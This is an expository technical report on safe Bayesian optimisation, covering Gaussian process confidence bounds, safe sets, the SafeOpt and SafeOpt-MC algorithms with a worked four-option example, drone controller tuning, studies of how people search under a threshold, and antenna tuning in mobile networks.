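# Balancing Exploration for the Task, Exploration for Safety, and Exploitation

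## The problem: finding the best option when some options must not be tried

Safe optimisation is the search for the best of many options by trying them, when some are dangerous to try and nobody knows beforehand which. Clinicians setting up a spinal implant look for the stimulation pattern that produces the most muscle activity, but some patterns hurt the patient. Engineers tuning a drone's controller want the drone to follow its course closely, but some settings make it crash. Trials are slow or expensive and give noisy readings, so the learner (a person or, more often, an algorithm) can run only a few.

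In the classic problem, where every option is safe to try, a trial has two possible uses. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that currently looks best, and *task exploration* means trying an option to learn how good it is. When some options may be unsafe, a trial has a third possible use. *Safety exploration*, or *expansion*, means trying an option already trusted to be safe in order to find out whether other options are safe too. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes this as an extended exploration-exploitation problem, in which every trial is used either to improve the choice among permitted options or to enlarge the set of permitted options.

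### Bandits, regret and optimism

The harmless version goes by the name of the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In round $t$ the learner chooses an option $x_t$ and receives a reading $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where the objective $f$ is a fixed but unknown function and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The usual yardstick is regret. If $x^*$ is the best option, round $t$ costs the learner $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

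$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \big).$$

Simple regret counts only the shortfall of the best option found so far. It suits a laboratory that will keep one final setting, whereas cumulative regret suits a website that recommends films, where every bad recommendation matters. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) points out that a guarantee on cumulative regret also gives one on simple regret, because the best of $T$ trials cannot be worse than their average. If the average regret, $R_T/T$, shrinks to zero, simple regret does too.

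Two obvious rules do badly. A learner that always takes the option with the highest estimate tends to settle on the first decent peak it finds. A learner that always takes the most uncertain option maps the whole function, including regions where no maximum could lie, and its choices do not even depend on the readings it has collected. Srinivas and colleagues combine the two in a rule called GP-UCB:

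$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t \, \sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the current estimate of $f$ at an option, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations the learner allows for. (Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as the square root of $\beta$, but most later papers and the formulas below use $\beta$ for the multiplier itself.) The sum is called an upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule is optimistic because it scores each option by the highest value it could plausibly have. An option can score highest because its estimate is high or because little is known about it. If the learner tries it and the result is lower than expected, its bound falls and the learner turns to other options.

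### Estimating an unknown function with a Gaussian process

A learner choosing among a few slot machines can keep a separate average for each. A controller with continuous settings has infinitely many options, so the learner needs a model that uses what it learns about one option to predict the values of its neighbours. Bayesian optimisation uses such a model, usually a Gaussian process (GP), to search for the maximum of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. A GP assigns every option a normal distribution of possible values, and the kernel, a function $k(x, x')$, sets how strongly the values at any two options vary together. The common squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2 / 2l^2)$, makes the values of close options nearly equal and those of distant options nearly independent, and the length scale $l$ determines what counts as close.

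After $n$ trials the mean and variance at any option $x$ have closed formulas. With a prior mean of zero and noise variance $\sigma_\nu^2$, they are

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma_\nu^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma_\nu^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

The vector $y_n$ holds the readings, $k_n(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and each tried option, $K_n$ holds the covariances among the tried options, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that depend on how closely $x$ is related to each tried option and how closely the tried options are related to one another. The variance is its prior value minus the amount that the trials explain.

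Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the learner observes a value $y$ at one option. The estimate there becomes $0.8y$ rather than $y$ because the reading is noisy, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45. At a neighbour whose covariance with that option is 0.8, the estimate becomes $0.64y$ and the standard deviation falls to 0.70. At a distant option with covariance 0.1, the estimate becomes $0.08y$ and the standard deviation barely changes. Safe optimisation relies on updates like the one at the neighbour, which let the learner find out something about an option without trying it.

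The confidence bounds at $x$ are $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, and everything that follows depends on whether the true value lies between them. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that it does, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all options and all rounds at once, when

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

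- $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$ in the space of functions that the kernel generates (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). Roughly, it limits how sharply $f$ may vary by the kernel's own standard of smoothness. The user has to supply it.
- $R$ limits the noise, whose tails may be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$.
- $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $t-1$ well-placed trials could reduce the uncertainty (entropy) about $f$. For the squared exponential kernel it grows only as a power of the logarithm of $t$.
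- $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user accepts. A tenfold cut in $\delta$ adds only 2.3 to the sum in the inner brackets.

The theorem treats $f$ as a fixed function, not a random draw, so the Gaussian model is only used for calculation. It also computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with a constant of $1 + 2/T$ in place of the noise variance. The bounds hold for all options and rounds at once, which matters more for safety than for regret. A regret guarantee can hold despite an occasional bad trial, but a learner that checks the bounds at every option before every trial can do something dangerous if just one of them fails. Few practitioners use the formula, however. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds that implementations usually set $\beta$ to 2 or some other constant, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) states that doing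 so invalidates the theoretical safety guarantee.

### What the learner may try, and what it can hope to find

Safety is modeled as a second unknown function, the constraint $s$. An option $x$ is safe if $s(x) \ge 0$, and any other limit can be handled by shifting $s$. In the best-known early formulation, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), the objective also served as the constraint and had to stay above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated the two because in robotics a good objective value does not guarantee safety. For example, an aggressive controller can have a small average error and still overshoot badly enough to break a limit. In the separated version, each trial returns a noisy reading of $f$ and another of $s$, and the learner keeps a GP estimate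 of each.

Before every trial the learner works out which options it may use. In the notation of Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the safe set after $n$ trials is

$$S_n = \{x : \mu_n^s(x) - \beta_n \sigma_n^s(x) \ge 0\} \cup S_{n-1}, \qquad S_0 = \{x_0\}.$$

An option is in the safe set if its lower confidence bound on $s$ is at least zero, or if it was in the set earlier. When $\beta$ follows a formula like the one Chowdhury and Gopalan derived, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every option in every safe set over the whole run is truly safe. The definition does not depend on $f$, so the safe set can include very poor options, and it excludes excellent ones while their safety is in doubt.

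The option $x_0$ is the safe seed, which the learner must have before it begins because otherwise no first trial is permissible. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest getting the seed from simulation or expert knowledge. They expect it to perform poorly, which is tolerable because it only has to be safe. After a decade of new algorithms, both *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) still assume a non-empty initial safe set.

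How far can a learner get from the seed? Sui and colleagues answer with an idealised learner, here restated for a separate constraint. Suppose that it knows $s$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ everywhere in some set of safe options $S$, and that $s$ cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance $d$ (a Lipschitz condition). It can then certify any option $x$ for which some $x'$ in $S$ satisfies

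$$s(x') - \varepsilon - L\, d(x, x') \ge 0.$$

Adding those options to $S$ gives a larger set, from which the learner can certify more options. This repeats until a round adds nothing. The highest value of $f$ in the final set is the *reachable safe optimum*. The definition includes the error $\varepsilon$ because no finite number of noisy readings determines $s$ exactly.

The reachable safe optimum can fall well short of the best safe option overall. The best option may lie in a second safe region, separated from the seed by an unsafe stretch too wide to cross without trying something unsafe or trusting a guess. A thin safety margin can also stop the learner, even when no nearby option is unsafe. Suppose options are one unit apart, with $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An option with $s = 1.2$ is enough to certify its neighbour as safe, since $1.2 - 0.1 - 1$ is positive, but an option with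 $s = 1.0$ is not, however safe the neighbour really is. No choice of trials can remove this limit, because it comes from the assumptions about $s$. Guarantees in this field therefore compare a method with the reachable safe optimum. An algorithm that ignores the constraint can do better than that optimum and so have negative regret, as plain GP-UCB did in the synthetic tests of Sui and colleagues.

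The constant $L$ is hard to choose. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong value leads to either excessive caution or unsafe trials, and in their quadrotor experiments they dropped it and relied on the GP bounds alone. They could still prove safety, but could no longer prove that the learner would explore everything reachable. Bottero and colleagues also do without $L$. They recover a proof of full exploration by redefining a reachable option as one that every GP whose bounds contain the true $s$ would eventually certify, starting from the seed.

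### Three meanings of "safe"

The strictest safety requirement is that every trial must satisfy the constraint with high probability. This suits a patient or a drone, where one bad trial does damage that later good trials cannot undo. The probability can cover the entire run, as it does with Chowdhury and Gopalan's $\beta$, or, more weakly, each trial separately. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial. With $\beta = 2$, an option that only just qualifies has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe if the GP model is right, and the risk accumulates over a long run of such trials.

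Safety can also be defined as a constraint on cumulative reward, as in a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues that Turchetta and colleagues cite. For example, a company testing new prices might accept a bad week as long as revenue since the start of the test stays above some floor. Under this rule, the learner may try an option of unknown quality once it has earned enough to cover the possible loss.

In the loosest sense, only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. Turchetta and colleagues put a 2014 method by Gelbart and colleagues in this group because it may violate the constraint while searching for a solution that satisfies it. This is reasonable when the trials are simulations, or when a failed prototype costs no more than a successful one.

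Whether a learner needs safety exploration depends on which of these meanings applies. If only the answer has to be safe, the learner can check whether an option is safe by trying it. If a budget covers losses, it can do the same once the budget allows. If every trial has to be safe, the learner must establish an option's safety by trying other options, and some of those trials may serve no other purpose.

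### Why task exploration can stall

Running an ordinary bandit rule inside the safe set sometimes expands the set without the extra effort, because the rule's readings also tighten the estimates of $s$. Early on, the edge of the safe set is often its least known part, so a rule that favors uncertain options samples there anyway.

Bottero and colleagues construct a one-dimensional case in which this fails. The options lie along a line, the initial safe set is an interval, and the best reachable option lies to the right of that interval. The learner uses max-value entropy search, which picks the trial expected to reveal most about the maximum value of $f$, and it may choose only within the safe set. Given what the learner knows, the best option inside the interval is probably near the left edge and almost certainly not near the right edge. Only measuring $s$ near the right edge could certify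 options further right, but a trial there would reveal almost nothing about the maximum within the interval, so it scores close to zero. The learner therefore keeps trying options on the left, and the safe set never grows far enough to include the best reachable option.

The rule is working as designed. It searches for the best permitted option, and the right edge is irrelevant to that search. According to Bottero and colleagues, task exploration pushes the boundary outwards only while the optimum might plausibly lie near it, and stops once the readings have ruled that out. More trials do not help, because they only make the learner more certain that the edge is poor.

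The same failure appears with UCB and in larger tests. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions on a grid of 50 by 50 options and, for each function, started from 100 random safe seeds. From every seed they ran 100 trials of GP-UCB restricted to the safe set and 100 of their own algorithm, SafeOpt, which also tries options that might enlarge the set. Restricted UCB had the higher average regret. In some runs it stayed at a local optimum because it never expanded the set past boundary options whose values lay just above the threshold. One function serves as both objective and constraint in their set-up, so barely safe options are also poor, and a rule that looks for high values tends to avoid them. On film ratings and spinal-stimulation data, however, the two methods sampled options of nearly the same average quality. Whether task exploration stalls depends on whether bad options must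 be tried before better ones can be reached.

### A four-option example

A small invented example illustrates the stall numerically, and the rules of later methods can be applied to it too. Four options, A, B, C and D, lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. After some trials, the learner has the GP estimates in the table, and $\beta = 2$.

| Option | Position | $f$: mean / st. dev. | $f$: lower to upper bound | $s$: mean / st. dev. | $s$: lower to upper bound | Certified safe |
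|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.3 | yes |
| C | 2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.7 | yes |
| D | 3 | 0.9 / 0.6 | −0.3 to 2.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | no |

A, B and C have lower bounds on $s$ above zero, so the learner may try them. D has about an 84 per cent chance of being safe under the model, but its lower bound is −0.5, so a learner that must keep every trial safe cannot try it. Ordinary UCB would choose D because its upper bound on $f$, 2.1, is by far the highest.

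Each permitted option illustrates one use of a trial. Trying A is exploitation, because A has the highest estimate. Trying B is task exploration, because B might be better than A. C cannot be better than A, because its upper bound of 0.6 lies below A's lower bound of 0.8. Trying C is safety exploration, because C is next to D and can help show whether D is safe. The example assumes that $s$ at D varies closely with $s$ at C and only weakly with $s$ at A and B, so trying C is the only way to find out whether D is safe.

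UCB confined to the safe set compares the upper bounds of 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.6 for C, and picks B. Suppose the readings at B confirm the estimate of 0.9. Once the standard deviation there has fallen from 0.3 to 0.15, B's upper bound equals A's, and the learner then divides its trials between the two. If the bounds hold, it never tries C, because A is worth at least 0.8 and so A's upper bound always stays above C's 0.6. The learner finishes with an option worth about 1.0 and has learned little about D.

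How much a trial of C would help to certify D depends on the correlation between $s$ at C and $s$ at D. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the reading has no noise. If the reading at C is 0.9, as expected, the standard deviation at D falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and its lower bound rises from −0.5 to −0.3, which is still too low for D to qualify. A reading of 1.3 would also raise the mean at D to 0.8 and bring the lower bound to zero, so that D just qualifies. The chance of a reading at least that high is about 16 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance that one exact reading at C certifies D rises to about 56 per cent. A trial of B would help much less if its correlation with D is 0.2, since even an exact reading at the top of B's range, 1.3, would leave D's lower bound at −0.28.

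D may not be worth the trouble. If the errors at A and D are independent, D has about a 43 per cent chance of beating A on the objective. Testing C earns an expected 0.2, compared with 1.0 for A. A learner judged by cumulative regret therefore loses an expected 0.8 each time it tests C instead of A, while one judged by simple regret only uses up a trial.

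## SafeOpt: measuring whichever useful point is most uncertain

In the four-option example, UCB confined to the safe set never tries C, because C cannot be the best option. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, also considers safe options that could help certify others as safe. In each round, the learner compares these with the safe options that could still be the best, and tries the one it knows least about.

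### One round of the algorithm

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for a single function $f$ that must stay above a threshold $h$, so in this report's notation $s = f - h$. The formulas below use separate symbols for $f$ and $s$ so that they also apply to the later version with separate constraints.

At the start of each round, the learner computes the interval from $\mu - \beta\sigma$ to $\mu + \beta\sigma$ for every option and keeps only the part that overlaps with the previous round's interval. Lower bounds therefore never decrease and upper bounds never increase, so an option that has qualified as safe stays qualified. Let $l_t$ and $u_t$ be the lower and upper ends of the resulting interval, with a superscript $f$ or $s$ for the function.

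The learner then rebuilds the safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' : l_t^s(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0\}.$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that $s$ can change per unit of distance. If $s$ is at least 0.6 at some option and $L$ is 2, then $s$ cannot drop below zero within a distance of 0.3, so the learner can trust every option in that radius without measuring it. In general the trusted radius is $l_t^s(x)/L$, so doubling $L$ halves it. Sui and colleagues estimated $L$ for their synthetic tests from the slopes of functions drawn from the GP, which works only as well as the kernel describes the real function.

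This test differs from the one in the previous section, where an option qualifies if its own lower bound is at least zero. Sui and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which an option qualifies by passing either test. The hybrid expands the set more aggressively and depends less on the choice of $L$, but the number of trials in their guarantee grows with the total number of options instead of the number that the learner can reach.

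With the safe set in hand, the learner draws up its two lists. The maximisers are

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t^f(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t^f(x')\}.$$

An option stays on this list as long as its most optimistic value is no lower than the best pessimistic value in the safe set. If the bounds hold, an option that fails the test cannot be the best one. The expanders are

$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t^s(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } x' \notin S_t\}.$$

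This is the test for the safe set with the upper bound instead of the lower one. It picks out the options that would certify something new if $s$ were as high there as it plausibly could be. SafeOpt counts how many new options each one might certify but only checks whether the count is above zero, so it treats an option that might certify one neighbour the same as one that might certify a hundred. The definition also ignores $f$ at the new options, so when the constraint is separate from the objective, the learner may work to certify options that are clearly poor. The later method GoOSE tries to avoid this waste.

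Finally, the learner tries the listed option with the widest interval,

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} \big(u_t(x) - l_t(x)\big),$$

adds the reading to the GP and starts the next round. A trial of an expander helps whichever way it turns out, since high readings eventually enlarge the safe set and low ones eventually remove the option from the list. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare this with a 2015 method by Schreiter and colleagues that tries the most uncertain option anywhere in the safe set. They consider that method inefficient because it spends trials on learning the whole function, including options that are neither promising nor useful for expansion.

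### The guarantee and its price

Sui and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$: every option the learner tries is safe, and after at most $t^*$ trials, the safe option with the highest lower bound on $f$ has a value of at least the reachable safe optimum minus $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the set of options is finite, the seed is safe, the function respects the Lipschitz constant and norm limit $B$ that the user supplied, and the noise averages zero and stays within a known limit. A later section covers what happens when the function violates the supplied constant or norm limit.

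The number $t^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma_\nu^{-2})},$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of options that a learner with exact readings could reach from the seed, and $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain. Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples $t^*$.

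The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set does not change. Within a stage, both lists can only shrink. Because the learner always tries the option with the widest interval, the largest width on the lists falls at a rate that depends on $\gamma$. Once that width has fallen to $\varepsilon$, if some reachable option is still uncertified, at least one expander has a high enough value and a narrow enough interval to certify a new option, so the set grows and a new stage begins. If every reachable option is certified, the maximisers' intervals are narrow enough to identify the best option to within $\varepsilon$. The set can grow at most once for each reachable option, so the number of reachable options appears in the formula.

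$t^*$ is nearly useless for predicting how many trials a user will need. In an example with four reachable options, the model treats their values as independent, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and $\beta$ is fixed at 2. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 247,000 trials, but trying each option 400 times, or 1,600 trials in total, would shrink every interval to a width of 0.1.

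The original theorem also requires a much larger $\beta$ than 2. Sui and colleagues used an older result, in which $\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$ and $B$ limits the squared norm. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 811 at the hundredth trial, so an option could not qualify through its own bound until its standard deviation fell to about a thousandth of its estimated margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues later adapted Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, which gives a $\beta$ of about 2.2 for the same values and a noise level of 0.1.

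In practice the user can ignore $t^*$ and stop as soon as the widest interval on the two lists is no wider than $\varepsilon$. The recommended option then has the same accuracy guarantee.

### Why there is no exploitation term

GP-UCB adds the estimate to the uncertainty, so it keeps trying good options. SafeOpt uses the estimate only to decide which options go on the lists, then picks the listed option with the widest interval. The option currently believed best is always a maximiser, but the learner returns to it only when its interval is the widest, which rarely happens once the learner knows it well. Berkenkamp and colleagues call the search among maximisers exploitation. In the terms used here it is task exploration, because the learner picks the maximiser it knows least about rather than the one it believes is best.

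Exploitation begins when learning ends and the user adopts the recommended option. This suits Sui and colleagues' goal, which they compare to best-arm identification, the bandit problem of finding the best option in as few trials as possible, regardless of the rewards from those trials. Their theorem bounds the shortfall of the final recommendation but not cumulative regret.

SafeOpt can still lose little reward while learning, as it did in the two tests on real data. For film recommendations, Sui and colleagues used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. They built a GP from 20 learned features per film, set the safety threshold at the average rating, and let each method recommend each person up to 300 films they had rated. One person's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had given the top rating of 5. SafeOpt went on to recommend *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and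 *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. The fourth choice of GP-UCB without the safety restriction was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below the threshold.

Over the whole test, SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable films than UCB did when confined to the safe set. The almost equal average ratings mentioned earlier show that expanding the safe set did little harm, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit either, because ratings run only from 1 to 5 and every method found a top-rated film within a few trials. The spinal data, from 351 stimulations of injured rats with 126 electrode configurations, gave a similar result.

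### SafeOpt-MC: separate constraints

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to an objective with any number of separate constraints and called it SafeOpt-MC. With $q$ constraints, each trial returns $q + 1$ readings, and every function has its own bounds. An option enters the safe set only if all constraints certify it, although each constraint may rely on a different safe neighbour. For the same reason, an option already counts as an expander if the upper bound of just one constraint would reach a new option, since other neighbours may take care of the remaining constraints. The maximisers depend on $f$ alone. The learner then tries the listed option with the widest interval for any function:

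$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} \ \max_{i \in \{f, s_1, \dots, s_q\}} \big(u_t^i(x) - l_t^i(x)\big).$$

The guarantee still holds, except that $\gamma$ now refers to $(q+1)t$ readings instead of $t$. Oddly, the rule may lead the learner to try an expander because its *objective* value is uncertain, even though that value has no bearing on whether other options are safe.

In the practical version, where Berkenkamp and colleagues do without the Lipschitz constant, the GP determines the expanders as well as the safe set. For each safe option $x$, the learner imagines a reading equal to the upper bound $u_t^s(x)$, updates the GP as if it had really seen that reading, and checks whether any new option would qualify:

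$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : l^s_{t,\,(x,\,u_t^s(x))}(x') \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } x' \notin S_t\}.$$

The extra subscript marks the lower bound after the imagined reading. The learner has to repeat the calculation for every safe option in every round, which can be slow.

### The four-option example, and a problem with units

We can apply SafeOpt-MC to the earlier table with $L = 1$, taking A, B and C as certified through their own bounds. The best lower bound on $f$ is A's 0.8. A and B are maximisers because their upper bounds on $f$, 1.2 and 1.5, exceed 0.8. C is not, because its upper bound is 0.6. D is the only uncertified option. C is an expander because it lies one unit from D and its upper bound on $s$ is 1.7, and $1.7 - 1$ is positive. B and A could not certify D, because they are two and three units away from it and their upper bounds on $s$ are only 1.3 and 1.2.

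The GP version gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.6 between C and D, a hypothetical exact reading of 1.7 at C would raise D's lower bound to 0.3, while no plausible reading at B would raise it above zero.

| Option | List | Width for $f$ | Width for $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | maximiser | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | maximiser | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | expander | 0.8 | 1.6 |

C's interval for $s$ is the widest, so the learner tries C. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 for both functions, readings match the estimates, and trying one listed option hardly affects the others. The learner then tries C, C, B, C and B. Those five trials earn about 2.4 in total, while five trials of A would have earned about 5.

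Whether trials of C can certify D depends on the test the learner uses. Under the Lipschitz test with $L = 1$, C's lower bound would have to reach 1.0, which cannot happen if $s$ at C is really 0.9. The learner would need about 99 trials of C before C's upper bound fell below 1.0 and C left the list, and D would still be uncertified. Under the GP test, with a correlation of 0.9 between C and D, about 20 trials of C would certify D.

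If we measure $f$ in units a tenth as large, all its values and its noise become ten times bigger. Both lists stay the same, because the tests for them compare $f$ only with $f$ and $s$ only with $s$. But the final choice changes, because it compares $f$ with $s$. B's interval for $f$ now has a width of 12, while C's interval for $s$ still has a width of 1.6, so the learner tries B. It tries B four times before it turns to C, and then only because C's interval for $f$, with a width of 8, has become the widest. The change of units alone makes the learner put off safety exploration and then return to it because of uncertainty about $f$, when the reason should be uncertainty about $s$.

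Berkenkamp and colleagues recognise that functions on different scales cause problems, and suggest either rescaling the data or scaling each width by the prior variance of its function. Dividing by the prior standard deviation makes the units cancel, but the balance between task exploration and safety exploration then depends on the priors. If both prior standard deviations are 1 in the original units, SafeOpt picks C, whose scaled width is 1.6, over B, whose scaled width is 1.2. If the user had assumed a prior standard deviation of 2 for $s$, C's scaled width would be 0.8 and SafeOpt would pick B. Information scores, which a later section covers, avoid comparing raw widths.

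### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, while overhead cameras tracked its position. They fixed the GP's settings before the flights, because fitting them during the search can produce bounds that do not contain the true function. Choosing the next setting to test took a laptop well under a second.

In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the learner tuned two gains of a linear controller. One gain sets how strongly the drone reacts to position errors, and the other sets how strongly it damps its own speed. Some values in the permitted range would certainly have caused a crash. Each trial was a five-second flight, scored by a weighted sum of position errors, movements and control effort. The safety constraint ruled out settings that performed much worse than the initial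 one, which was poor but stable. With $\beta = 2$, the learner made 30 flights without trying an unsafe setting and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. The first few trials stayed close to the initial setting, later ones spread out to expand the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best setting. These phases came from the interval widths and were not programmed explicitly. The widest intervals tend to lie at the edge of the safe set until the learner has explored that edge.

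The same one-metre task with a nonlinear controller showed why the constraint needs to be separate. The learner now tuned a damping ratio and a time constant, with lower time constants producing more aggressive flying. The objective was the root-mean-square tracking error. When a minimum level of performance was the only constraint, the learner started from a time constant of 0.9 and certified values as low as 0.3, and the run ended in a serious crash. Aggressive settings amplify sensor noise and can make the drone unstable, but the tracking error did not adequately reflect this danger.

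Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. This limit was tight, because the manoeuvre is hard to fly with less than about 0.4. The learner stopped expanding before it broke the limit. It moved towards higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly lower time constants without excessive rotation.

In another test, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The limits were a tracking error of 0.2 metres and the same rate of rotation as before, and every setting the learner tried respected both. Berkenkamp and colleagues then treated speed as a *context*, a variable that affects the outcome but that someone other than the learner sets. The GP used results from one speed to predict results at nearby speeds, and they always chose the highest speed at which it could already certify a setting as safe.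 They reached 1.8 metres per second, above which the drone would have exceeded the limit on tracking error. The best settings at that speed were less aggressive than at one metre per second, so a controller tuned only for slow flight would have been too aggressive.

These flights are good evidence that the method can tune a real machine without damage when the constraint covers whatever could cause the damage. They are weaker evidence that the expanders help, because no experiment compared SafeOpt-MC with UCB confined to the safe set. Some or all of the expansion might have happened without a separate list of expanders. All the experiments also used one type of drone and tuned two parameters at a time.

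### How people search under a threshold

Psychologists have used SafeOpt's lists to study how people handle the same problem. *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments. In one, 61 people chose among 21 positions on a line. Each position gave a noisy reward, and neighbouring positions gave similar rewards. Participants saw one safe position at the start of each round and then had up to ten choices, but a reward below a red line ended the round. In the other experiment, 62 people searched a two-dimensional grid over ten rounds. Five of the rounds ended if a reward fell below 50, and the other five had no threshold.

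For each choice, Schulz and colleagues worked out which options a GP learner with $\beta = 3$ would have put in the safe set and on each list. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much membership in the safe set and in each list raised the odds that a person would choose an option. The table gives the coefficients, and its last row comes from a later analysis of the line experiment. A coefficient of 1.57 multiplies the odds by about 4.8, and a coefficient of zero leaves them unchanged.

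| Data | Safe | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 2016 analysis | 1.57 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Grid with threshold, 2016 analysis | 2.11 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Grid without threshold, 2016 analysis | 1.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Line, 2018 analysis | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.44 |

People favoured safe options in both experiments. They favoured maximisers mainly in the easier one and largely ignored expanders. Schulz and colleagues also fitted decision trees to the choices, using probabilities instead of the lists. On the line, the best tree first checked whether an option was likely to be safe, then whether it was likely to beat the best one so far. On the grid, it used only the probability of being safe.

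*Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018) went further and predicted individual choices. It combined two models of learning, a GP and a model that learns about each option separately, with four rules for choosing: UCB, a lower confidence bound that penalises uncertainty, the probability of beating the best option so far, and the probability of being safe, meaning above the threshold. The researchers fitted each combination to all but one of a person's rounds and tested it on the remaining round, using a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. In the line experiment, the probability of being safe predicted choices better than any other rule. With that rule, the GP fitted no better than the other model, so the data give little evidence that people generalised across positions as a GP does.

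The experiments support only part of SafeOpt as a description of people's behaviour, although the 2016 paper concludes that safe optimisation describes it well. Participants' choices fit the safe set, but they fit the maximisers in only one of the two experiments and did not fit the expanders. The studies did not test whether people pick the option with the widest interval. Ignoring expanders may not have been a mistake, because participants earned money from every choice and had at most ten choices in a round, which left little time to profit from a larger safe set. Schulz and colleagues suggest the short rounds as one explanation and a fear of falling below the threshold as another.

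### A head start from other antennas

The number of safety trials matters in mobile networks because judging a new setting on a live network can take a day. Operators adjust the tilt of an antenna or the width of its beam. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applies SafeOpt-MC to this problem in simulation. For tilt, the objective is the average data rate per user, and the constraint requires that enough users receive an acceptable signal.

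Their algorithm, CoSBO, chooses trials by the same rule as SafeOpt-MC but starts with data from another antenna. To tune the tilt of a new antenna, it compares that antenna with others on a parameter, such as beam width, for which it already has estimates for all of them. It picks the antenna with the most closely correlated results and adds ten of that antenna's data points on tilt to the new antenna's GP. The GP also takes the correlation as a context, so the borrowed data count for less than the new antenna's own readings.

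Castell Blasco and Bouton compared CoSBO with SafeOpt-MC on 15 simulated networks, which combined five city maps with three levels of traffic. They used ten starting points for each network and 60 trials per run. CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would save a week at one trial a day. For beam width, the two performed about equally, though CoSBO was slightly better on average early on. When they deliberately borrowed from the least similar antennas, whose average correlation was 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

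They also dealt with the problem of units by rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1. This was easy in simulation, where they knew the true minimum and maximum, but an operator would have to estimate both from past records.

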